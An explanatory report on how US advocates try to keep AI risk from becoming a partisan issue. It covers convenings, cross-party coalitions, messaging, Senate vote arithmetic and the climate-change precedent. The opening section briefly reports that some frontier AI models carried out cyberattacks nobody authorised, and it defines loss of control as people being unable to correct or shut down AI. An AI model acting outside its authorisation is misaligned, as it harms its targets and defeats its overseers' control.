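# Reducing partisan division over AI risk: cross-party meetings, coalition-building and choice of message

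## What partisan division over AI risk means, and the two proposed remedies

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a major issue in American politics in 2026. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and some of these have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, December 2026) reported that advocacy groups, technical experts and even some heads of AI companies were urging Congress to step in. Both main parties include people who want government action and people who resist it. Many who want action fear that Republican and Democratic politicians will come to hold opposed positions on AI, as they did on climate change. They have proposed two main remedies: meetings between leaders from opposed camps, and campaigns for practical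 steps that many groups want, each for its own reasons.

### Kinds of division, and where they appear

Political scientists distinguish two things that people call "polarisation". Issue polarisation means that the parties' supporters or leaders move apart in their positions on a policy question. Affective polarisation means dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever they think about policy. According to *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019), researchers usually measure this dislike by asking people in surveys to rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the other party's rating from that of the person's own party. The average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, with a dip at the very end. Almost all of the rise came from colder feelings towards the other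 party.

Dislike between parties can grow even as their policy differences shrink, so AI rules could in principle lose support just because the other party proposed them. Iyengar and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how strong partisan bias can be, though it did not involve technology or policy. Participants chose which of two high-school students should get a scholarship. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance that a partisan picked that applicant never rose above 30%.

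The simplest measure of partisan division on a single survey question is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Republicans' and Democrats' answers. This gap can widen without anyone changing their mind about the question, because voters may switch to the party that already agrees with them.

Politicisation is the process by which parties come to contest an issue. In *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, Chinn, Hart and Soroka used computer analysis to study climate articles in major American newspapers. They found that politicians appeared more and more often and scientists less, which they count as politicisation, and that the language of Democrats and Republicans grew markedly different, which they count as polarisation. An issue can therefore become prominent in political news before the parties have settled on opposite sides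 of it, much as AI appeared to in 2026.

Voters, party leaders and the groups that campaign on AI can each divide over AI risk without the others doing so. Iyengar and colleagues note that members of Congress have moved apart on policy, while scholars still argue over whether the public has. Rachel Kleinfeld of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Dems Take Note*, holds that Americans are less ideologically divided than they believe, and that the most politically engaged people misjudge the divide most. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI development was going "too fast", a majority too large to come from one party alone.

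Political leaders sent mixed signals that same month. The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action, the Hindustan Times reported, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that rushed rules would lose the race to China. President Donald Trump called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax". But his vice-president, J.D. Vance, said that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop, and a Republican senator, Josh Hawley, co-sponsored the toughest of the bills with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal. Such statements matter because supporters who know little about an issue use them as party cues when forming their own views.

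The campaigning groups don't divide neatly by party either. Much of their election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) shows that the two best-funded networks, Leading the Future (for the industry) and Public First (for binding safety rules), each run one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In August, Axios advised readers not to expect clean party platforms on AI before the elections (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). New York's centrist governor and a progressive state senator, both Democrats, disagreed over how long to halt the building of data centres, the large sites that house AI computers.

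### What "AI risk" covers

"AI risk" covers several dangers that have little in common beyond the technology. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Those who fear it most are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. They consider it an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Misuse means that people turn AI to harmful ends, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The term also covers job loss and harm to children, the latter mostly from chatbots. Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies or officials will use AI to escape the checks that bind everyone else, for example through surveillance.

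Which of these a group cares about depends a good deal on whom it answers to. A teachers' union has members whose work may change or vanish, and a family organisation hears from parents. People inside the AI companies see what the newest models do in tests. According to Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, listed economic disruption, cyber and biological attacks and loss of control when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), found congressional candidates from both parties campaigning instead on lost jobs, on children's safety and on electricity bills, which many voters blame on data centres.

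This difference also affects how laws are drafted. One House bill would let the government suspend AI models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk, which the drafters define as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. Harm to a single child from a chatbot would fall far below that threshold. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, told the Hindustan Times that advocates may have to compromise on two matters to win support from both parties. One is whether bills should cover only existential risks, among which he counts AI-made biological weapons, or also company liability and children's use of chatbots. The other is how easily the government could shut down a model.

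### The camps

AI safety advocates worry most about loss of control and about misuse that could kill large numbers of people. Many of them come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the century's most pressing existential threat by 2019. Its most influential funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Part of the advocates' case is that if the people building superintelligence admit it might end badly for everyone, governments should set binding rules before they succeed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the AI companies' course to Russian roulette. Yet some of the camp's political money comes from an AI company,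 Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, according to Gage.

AI ethics advocates focus on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about people, and many distrust talk of extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks. *Strange bedfellows inside the secret AI summit that united left and right* (2026) quotes her view that the letter took questionable ideas as given and set priorities that served the institute's supporters. Other ethics advocates see room for both concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has asked for a definition of safety that covers the full range of harms, and argues that testing before release and clearer accountability would help against many of them at once.

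Labour and progressive groups ask who owns AI and who gains from it. Gage calls a faction that draws on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors the "AI Populists", and says they believe the problem is who controls the technology, not the technology itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly argues that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, combines this with the safety advocates' argument. He has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, arguing that many of the most knowledgeable people say nobody can control it.

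Religious and family conservatives care about children, work and the standing of the family, and they suspect that the president's advisers don't. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main AI adviser spoke for Big Tech, and that Big Tech's interests clash with those of Trump's voters. He wanted the president to listen to the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers.

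Populist Republicans overlap with them but argue more from nation and class. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the right between technology libertarians such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen and nationalists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson. In its serious form, the nationalist worry is that a fully automated country could grow rich and strong without benefiting the people who live in it. Humans First, a group chaired by a veteran of the Tea Party movement, campaigns for an "America First AI policy" and against data centres. It is unclear how much of the right the group represents. Some conservative outlets accuse it of being a front for the left, and people close to the administration told Axios that it has no influence in the White House.

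Technology investors and officials who oppose new regulation have several reasons, though not all of them share every one. They expect AI to bring growth and jobs, and they think delay would give China the lead. They also argue that heavy rules favor large companies, which can afford lawyers, over small ones. In his December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objected that differing state rules burden start-ups, that some push companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. Most of these opponents accept some federal law. Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, told Axios for *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) that it wants a single national framework that creates jobs, beats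 China and keeps children and other users safe. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 also covers child protection and electricity costs.

In *The devil you know*, Leicht points out that the technology right offers the president expertise, business ties and money, while the Christian right and the jobs populists bring voters in states that Republicans need. Safety advocates who want Republican votes therefore have a reason to seek allies in the last two groups.

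### Why Washington needs both parties

The debate over partisan division is mostly American because of how the United States makes law. In a parliamentary system, a governing majority can usually pass its own bills. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote by prolonging debate. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is a large majority by recent standards, but still four votes short of 60 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would still require 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. A treaty to limit AI, whether with China or another country, would also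 need two thirds of the Senate.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opening for light rules that address the core concerns without giving up innovation. He reasons that any bill must get past the veto of an administration that prefers light regulation.

The two-party system makes division harder to avoid, because once one party adopts a cause, people who dislike that party have only one obvious alternative. States can often act despite this division, because one party controls the whole state government and can pass laws without the other's support. Democratic governors in California and New York have signed laws that make AI companies report safety incidents. Much of the fight is therefore over pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. Trump's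 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money, and in December 2026 members of Congress still had not agreed on whether a federal law should pre-empt the states.

### The two remedies

A convening is an invited meeting whose organiser chooses the participants and agenda to build agreement or trust. One example is a closed meeting in New Orleans that drew people from left and right. Organisers hope such meetings will lead to a law. They invite people with influence in their own camps, such as a union president and a pastor, who would identify shared demands in private and then sign a statement or found a standing group. Participants would take those demands back to their camps, where followers would hear them from someone they already trust. A Republican member of Congress who had thought of AI rules as a Democratic cause would then hear about them from churches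 in the district, and could co-sponsor a bill without looking like a defector.

*Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post for effective altruists, sets out a fairly full version of this plan. It proposes bipartisan meetings, joint statements by experts from both sides and yearly briefings for politicians, so that no group becomes the symbolic "owner" of AI safety. The worst case, according to the post, is that one party comes to oppose safety measures completely, which would leave little hope of averting the dangers in the long run. The post is better evidence of what advocates intend than of what works, because its writer disclaims expertise on politicisation and used language models to find and summarise the research. People who run such meetings also have doubts. Second Thoughts, in *A Coalition For The Future*, warns that The Curve, a conference for people with very different views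 on AI, could split into the opposing factions of the coming political fights.

The second remedy is to choose and word demands so that they attract a cross-party coalition. In such a coalition, groups from opposed political camps back the same demand, often for different reasons. Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical step and leave their principles aside. Testing AI models before release is a natural candidate. A safety advocate wants tests to catch models that might escape control, a parents' group wants them to catch chatbots that harm children, and an ethics researcher wants them to catch bias. Limits on surveillance may be another candidate. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, has looked to work with libertarian Republicans to close the loopholes that let brokers collect Americans' data.

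Advocates disagree about the wording. *Preventing AI safety politicization* recommends universal language, such as concern for future generations. It also wants safety advocates to keep a careful distance from AI ethics, which it describes as "left-coded", without appearing hostile to it. Moral reframing instead means arguing for a policy from values that the particular audience already holds. *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics* shows how that might sound to national conservatives in its argument about a rich country that does its own people no good. With either approach, the message should first win over voters in both parties. Candidates then see that backing the demand won't lose them support in their own party, and a bill can get the Republican and Democratic sponsors it needs. The same pressure could instead push a president or the companies into an agreement without Congress.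 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed one in September 2026, though it is voluntary and relies mostly on the companies' own controls and on auditors.

Both remedies make sense mainly if regulation fares worse once it is identified with a single party, and some campaigners deny that it does. Gage reports that the AI Populists want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

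## Why issues become partisan, and whether advocates should try to prevent it

A policy question usually becomes partisan through several processes at once. People other than the specialists who used to handle it get involved, voters learn where their own party stands, one camp comes to be seen as owning the issue, and opinions on separate questions sort into two opposing sets. Campaigners on AI disagree about how far they can interrupt these processes and whether they would gain much by doing so.

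### From a small circle to open conflict

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described the escape in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They begin with what they call a policy monopoly, in which a few agencies, congressional committees and interest groups run an issue among themselves and policy changes in small steps. These insiders keep control as long as outsiders accept a reassuring picture of the issue and no rival institution takes an interest. American nuclear power worked like this in the 1950s, when people associated it with cheap electricity and progress.

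Then an accident, a scandal or a social movement damages the policy's image. Journalists look for new angles, politicians who weren't involved see something to gain, and critics take their complaints to whichever court, committee or state government will hear them. Each newcomer draws in others, and policy can change abruptly after decades of small adjustments.

Baumgartner and Jones were explaining bursts of attention, though, which don't have to divide the parties. After the attacks of September 2001, aviation security went from a specialist matter to a national emergency, and the Senate passed its aviation security bill by 100 votes to none. Advocates who fear politicisation point to gun control instead. On their account, officials treated it mainly as crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting in Cincinnati and turned the group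 from hunting and marksmanship to the defence of gun rights. Laws then grew more extreme in both directions: some states let people carry guns without a permit, and others let judges take guns from people who seem dangerous. This account is somewhat oversimplified, since Congress had already passed a fiercely contested Gun Control Act in 1968. The example is also a weak argument for simply avoiding conflict, because the conflict produced the stricter laws as well as the looser ones.

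AI safety once looked like it was becoming a policy monopoly. For years researchers, executives and the policymakers they knew discussed it behind closed doors, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. By the autumn of 2026 party leaders were arguing about it in public. Some safety advocates had hoped that experts would agree on standards before politicians got involved, as engineers did with aviation, but that chance has mostly gone, at least in Washington.

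Party cues matter most at this stage, when an issue is prominent but still unfamiliar. A voter would need hours to judge whether a rule on testing AI models makes sense, but learns in seconds who proposed it. The voter therefore assumes the rule is probably fine if a trusted leader supports it, and probably not if a loathed one does. Once enough of a party's supporters reason this way, its politicians risk losing a primary if they break with the party's position. Fewer of them do so, which makes the cue clearer and leads more supporters to follow it. This loop needs a reasonably clear signal to start, and in September 2026 Republicans heard nearly opposite messages on AI from Trump and Vance.

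A camp comes to "own" an issue when outsiders assume that anyone who raises it belongs to that camp. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay addressed to the safety movement, describes one way this happens. An advocate asks for limits on AI companies and also posts about immigration, feminism and the Middle East. A sceptical conservative who might have accepted the limits assumes they come with the advocate's other positions and rejects them all. Opponents with money at stake will encourage that assumption, as fossil-fuel companies did with climate change. Some demands also sound partisan whoever makes them. The essay's examples are "regulate tech companies", which sounds left-wing, and "beat China", which sounds right-wing.

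Outsiders may also distrust a camp because it seems to be gathering power. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned the AI safety movement about this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He pointed out that the movement raises a great deal of money, seeks influence inside governments and companies, and favours people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants. He didn't think this was selfish or necessarily mistaken. But people tend to resist a group that is gaining power, whatever its stated motives, because good motives are easy to claim. He advised putting more effort into informing the public and into mechanisms that stop anyone from gaining too much control over AI. The same concern applies to invitation-only meetings, which can look like a grab for influence to people who weren't invited.

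Partisan sorting means that logically unrelated opinions line up with group membership, until you can predict a person's other views from one of them. It can begin among experts. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked companies to stop training the most capable AI systems for at least six months, and some AI ethics researchers attacked its priorities. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a paper for a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that people then described the whole field as two hostile sides, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", although the two overlap and share a good deal of goodwill.

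Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer people with mixed views who can explain each side to the other. They add that when sorting is low, any majority is likely to include some members of every minority, which makes it harder for the majority to trample on minorities. They therefore want researchers to act as "surprising validators", who speak up when they agree with the supposed other side. This also helps colleagues who privately agree but keep quiet because each thinks nobody else does. Their other proposals include organisations with separate departments for separate concerns, and empirical tests of disputed claims where possible.

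Much of the paper's evidence comes from press articles, blogs and social media, where quarrelsome people are easiest to find. Researchers also differ from voters, who mostly support a party long before they have a view on AI. So the paper's account of how a split among experts could give each party a ready-made position is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how likely that is.

### Agreement on a step without agreement on the reasons

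Coalition-builders hope to avoid these problems by asking people to agree on less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the underlying theory in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He found that judges with very different philosophies often agree on a result and on a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper question alone. Citizens do the same when they vote to protect an endangered species, some because they think nature has rights and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

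Such agreements let people act when they have no time to settle first principles, or no hope of doing so. They are also easier on the losers, who lose one decision without being told that their whole outlook is wrong. Sunstein did not think they were always good. People can just as easily agree on an unjust result, and an agreement with little theory behind it gives poor guidance for the next case.

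Scholars of AI were trying to reconcile their own factions well before political parties took an interest. Seth Baum, in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), called the factions "presentists" and "futurists". He wanted both to unite around building AI for society's benefit, in opposition to colleagues who build it purely for its intellectual interest. He thought they should often lead with near-term problems, because policymakers cared more about those. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the division was a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected.

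Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into this debate in *Bridging the gap* (2021), proposing that near-term and long-term scholars pick particular policy projects that serve both and otherwise keep their own perspectives. People would have to do much less than under Baum's plan, since nobody would have to join a new faction. However, all these writers had scholars in mind, and most of those scholars already wanted governments to do something about AI. A cross-party coalition has to keep together people who may distrust one another on nearly everything else, and who answer to members or voters with the same distrust.

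If a bill made companies test their most capable models before release and send the results to a federal office, a trade union, a church group and a security hawk (someone who puts national defence first) could all back it without having to believe that AI could escape human control. The union might do so because employers will use these models in hospitals and warehouses, and its members will be injured or blamed when a model fails. The church group might be concerned that children in its congregations confide in chatbots, and a test might reveal that a model encourages self-harm. The hawk might back the bill because a test might reveal that a model helps terrorists design a pathogen or foreign hackers break into a power company.

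The agreement lasts roughly until the bill has to spell out details. If it covers only the most capable models, it will miss many of the companion chatbots the church group worries about, because they run on smaller models. The hawk wants the test results classified, because a public account of how a model helps with pathogens would help a terrorist, while the union wants them published. They differ most over what should follow a failed test. The church group would keep the model away from children and the union would demand a say over its use at work, but the hawk might want the armed forces to have it sooner. A safety advocate would add that testing before release does nothing about a dangerous model that a company is still training or uses only in-house.

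When coalition members disagree over the details of a bill, its drafters often leave those details to an agency. That gets the bill passed, but the members then have to argue over the details before officials whom the president appoints, and the best-connected member will probably do better than the others. A requirement only to test models and report the results could still survive these disputes. Support for a licensing system, under which companies need permission to release a model, would be much harder to hold together because the system has to define what counts as failure.

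### How many votes a coalition has to find

A bill needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 House members to survive a veto if everyone votes. By early December 2026, Democrats had won 260 seats in the new House and would hold 56 in the Senate, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats were awaiting runoffs on 12 December, with Republicans the favourites in both. If Republicans win both, they will have 175 House seats. They went into the elections with a 53-47 majority in the outgoing Senate, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026).

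The table assumes that every Democrat supports a bill on AI and that everyone votes. It counts independents with the party they caucus with, and rounds a third of the number of Republicans down to a whole number.

| Chamber | Democrats | Republicans needed to pass the bill | Republicans needed to override a veto | Total votes if a third of Republicans join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing Senate | 47 | 13 | 20 | 64 |
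| New Senate | 56 | 4 | 11 | 70 |
| New House | 260 | 0 | 30 | 318 |

If Republicans are solidly opposed, the bill fails in the new Senate by four votes. If a third of Republicans in each chamber defect, it passes and both chambers can override a veto, though a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans would be enough. In the outgoing Senate, defections by a third of Republicans would end a filibuster but leave the bill three votes short of an override.

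These are best cases, because each Democrat who votes no has to be replaced by another Republican, and a Republican who likes a bill may still refuse to override a president of the same party. Trump's position therefore matters a lot. If he were willing to sign, advocates would need four Republican senators and no House Republicans, which is seven fewer votes in the Senate and 30 fewer in the House than an override would take. He has left some room for this. According to Shutt and Figueroa, in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, he expects to veto bill after bill at first and then name the changes that would get his signature.

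Democrats have two ways to avoid the 60-vote rule, but neither helps much with AI. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*), but they must concern spending and taxes. Funding for a government testing office might qualify, but a requirement that companies test their AI systems almost certainly wouldn't. A simple majority could also weaken or abolish the filibuster, and Schumer has promised his colleagues a discussion about doing so. Trump could still veto whatever they then passed, so *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) suggests that even the most sweeping change to the filibuster may have no effect until 2029.

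People who want less regulation could also build a cross-party coalition, so such a coalition isn't necessarily one that safety advocates would like. If every Republican supported a bill that only pre-empted state AI laws, and Trump was ready to sign it, the bill would need votes from 16 Democratic senators and 43 House Democrats. A third of the Democrats in each chamber would be enough. However, Democratic leaders will control which bills reach a vote, so they could block it.

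### Is division worth avoiding?

How much it would matter to lose one party's support depends on which policies one thinks AI requires. Someone who believes survival depends on a treaty with China needs 67 senators and can't get them from one party. If incident reports and whistleblower protection would be enough, advocates can get a fair amount from sympathetic US states. Even a hostile party usually accepts some rules. Majorities on both sides of the gun debate, for example, would keep guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. So the fear that politicisation means disaster is strongest among people who think only drastic measures will do, and others have less reason to hold back because of it.

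*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses a story about an astronomer to argue for avoiding partisanship. She finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and testifies to Congress about it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. Under the essay's proposal, the movement would still engage in politics, as it must to win treaties and limits on some of the world's richest companies, but it would give up "hobby politics", meaning every cause it could drop without hurting the main one. Organisations would endorse candidates only over AI, if at all, and anyone with a public role would keep quiet about other issues. The movement would also cultivate champions in both parties.

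This advice is easy to follow and probably sound, but the essay's own account of climate change suggests that it won't do much to prevent partisan division. The essay mostly blames an industry that spent decades making the issue look left-wing, and remedies that happened to match what the left already wanted. Activists would have faced both even if they had kept silent about every other issue. The AI industry has so far behaved differently, since its main political network funds both Democrats and Republicans. That may do more to keep the parties from dividing over AI than any self-restraint by safety advocates, although the network wants lighter rules.

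Others doubt that anyone can prevent the division. One reader who later returned to Ngo's essay argued that Americans' social identities now line up so closely with their parties that any prominent issue will polarise unless the country changes its voting system. If so, advocates face a trade-off, because a law needs public attention and attention brings polarisation. This isn't a general rule, since the Senate still passes some prominent bills with large majorities from both parties. But the two remedies tend not to address the risk that an issue with too little attention to cause party conflict may also have too little for Congress to act on it.

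In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) rejects the trade-off. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but he doesn't think partisan campaigns have that effect when the policy is popular. In his view, politicians can gain from adopting a popular cause without harming it. Partisan critics attacked Trump over tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis, and Lovely says Trump backed down on both because the policies were unpopular and the attacks hurt him. When Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right replied that they couldn't stand him but he had a point. Lovely concludes that advocates should make AI as prominent an issue as possible, through partisan figures with big audiences on both sides, until Trump feels he has to act.

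Lovely's premise about popularity looks reasonable for now, given how many Americans think AI is moving too fast. However, a general complaint is easier to agree with than a particular law, and support could fall once opponents start talking about the law's costs. The tariff example is weaker than it seems, because financial pressure may have influenced Trump more than the Democrats did. When he suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, investors were selling American government bonds, and he said he had been watching the bond market. On AI, financial pressure would discourage him from acting, as Lovely recognises. He expects Trump to see a halt to frontier development as bad for the stock market, and thinks persuading him will be exceedingly difficult. Trump was also undoing his own recent decision when he backed down on tariffs, whereas a law on AI would need him to do something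 new.

Long before AI was a national issue, some effective altruists argued for choosing a side. They said that much reform has come through one party, and that a faction that takes up a cause gives it money, staff and time in Congress, while everyone can agree with a bipartisan idea and then ignore it. Some large reforms have passed this way. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, without any Republican votes, and passed big climate subsidies in 2022 on the vice-president's casting vote. But in both cases they held the presidency and both chambers, and they had either 60 Senate votes when they needed them or a bill about money. Before 2029, they will have none of these advantages for a law on AI testing except control of Congress.

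One-party laws also vary in how long they last. Republicans fell one Senate vote short of repealing the Affordable Care Act in 2017, but they cut back the Inflation Reduction Act's climate subsidies in 2025. An advocate who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could sensibly accept the risk that a later Congress will undo a one-party law, and wait for a friendly president, but one who expects it by 2029 has to work with Trump and the Republicans now in office.

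People who oppose new regulation may see less reason to avoid a partisan contest. If one party promises strict rules on AI and the other promises light ones, voters can choose between them and later punish the party that got it wrong. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association called for more distinct parties for roughly this reason. Bipartisan agreement also does not guarantee good policy, as in 2002, when 77 senators from both parties voted to authorise the invasion of Iraq. The objection to avoiding a contest is strong when private meetings settle a position before the public has heard the arguments. It is weaker if a mistake with AI would be permanent, because punishing a party afterwards would come too late, but the two sides disagree about whether AI could do permanent damage.

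Some of the AI safety movement's critics worry more about its size than about which party it works with. A Transformer article reports that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. It proposes that safety advocates join forces with the many more people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this would backfire. He argues that a movement for everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk and would waste the safety movement's reputation for expertise on popular causes that make poor law. Alex McCoy of Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI with or without the safety advocates, and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up.

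They could both be right. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so safety advocates have little popular support to lose. For the same reason, their partners would have little reason to defend the clauses on superintelligence when negotiators start cutting. Safety advocates could join such a coalition and still refuse to support a bill without those clauses, but that threat only works if their partners need their support.

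The broader base also has to reach beyond the left. In the comments on the Transformer article, one reader agreed that the movement should stop avoiding politics but warned that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The reader's model was the campaign against Republican senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, in which many Trump supporters took part. The reader thought the populist right would respond to a warning about permanent unemployment on government payments, with no way to get ahead by hard work, as long as it wasn't presented as one of a list of progressive causes. One reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* made the opposite complaint, that the movement's coolness towards the left had sent idealists to work at AI companies, where they ended up contributing to the race. The reply was that much of the left regards AI as a scam, which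 makes it an odd ally for people who fear that AI will become too capable.

Another reader expected AI risk to divide nationalists from internationalists, and doubted that it would divide left from right at all. That split would divide both American parties, and it would matter most for a treaty. Humans First, an "America First" group, is already trying to work across the left-right divide, and McCoy's job there is to recruit the left.

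## Earlier issues: climate change, ozone and other comparisons

People who fear a partisan fight over AI usually have climate change in mind. American voters didn't start out divided on it. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 on how much people personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans gave almost the same answers. She added each person's six answers into a score from 0 to 18 and estimated the difference in scores between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex. The difference was about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010.

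### How opinion on climate change divided

Gallup also asks when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the percentage in each party who said the effects had already begun. The 1998 figures come from Guber, and those for 2001 to 2010 come from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011). The latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 poll.

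| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 (Republicans higher) |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The two parties moved at different times. Between 1998 and 2007 the Democratic figure rose by 24 points, while the Republican one ended about where it began. Republicans then dropped 17 points in three years and have stayed near that lower level since. Only a few hundred Republicans answered each poll, so a change of four or five points may be noise, but a 17-point drop is too large to be. McCright and Dunlap also checked whether the makeup of the Republican group had changed. It had shrunk a little and become slightly older, richer and more conservative, but they thought these changes were too small to explain the result.

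Between 2001 and 2026, the share of Democrats who told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of Republicans fell from 52% to 28%. The Pew Research Center has asked for ten years whether the federal government should do more about climate change, and the partisan gap has never fallen below 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Worry depends partly on who is president. Gallup (2023) found that the share of Democrats who worried a great deal rose from 57% in 2016 to 78% in 2020, under Trump, then fell to 65% by the third year of Joe Biden's presidency.

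Politicians seem to have divided before voters did. McCright and Dunlap cite a 2007 *National Journal* poll of members of Congress, in which 95% of the Democrats but 13% of the Republicans agreed that human activity had been proven to be warming the Earth. That gap was 82 points, compared with 24 among voters the same year, although only 72 members took part and the question differs from Gallup's.

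### Organised doubt, or cues from party leaders?

McCright and Dunlap mainly blame the partisan divide over climate change on a campaign to discredit the science. *The Climate Change Denial Campaign* recounts that the issue reached the public agenda in 1988, when the scientist James Hansen told the Senate during a severe drought that global warming had begun. In the early 1990s, fossil-fuel companies, conservative foundations and think tanks began promoting a small number of scientists who disputed the evidence. Journalists who felt bound to present both sides quoted these dissenters far more than their scientific standing justified. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders took up the same claims. According to *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, the campaigners argued that the science was becoming less certain and that climate policy was increasingly certain to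 do harm.

This campaign is well documented, but its effect is harder to show. McCright and Dunlap argue in *Defeating Kyoto* that conservative opposition was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gases. But five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Democrats from coal and car-making states had their own reasons for that vote, so climate policy could evidently fail without a partisan split.

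The 2011 study doesn't settle the matter either. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten years of Gallup polls and used regressions to estimate the effect of party while holding age, income, religiosity and other traits constant. They found that the parties had moved apart on all four questions they examined. But the regressions include no measure of what the think tanks or companies did, so the result is consistent with the campaign explanation but doesn't test it.

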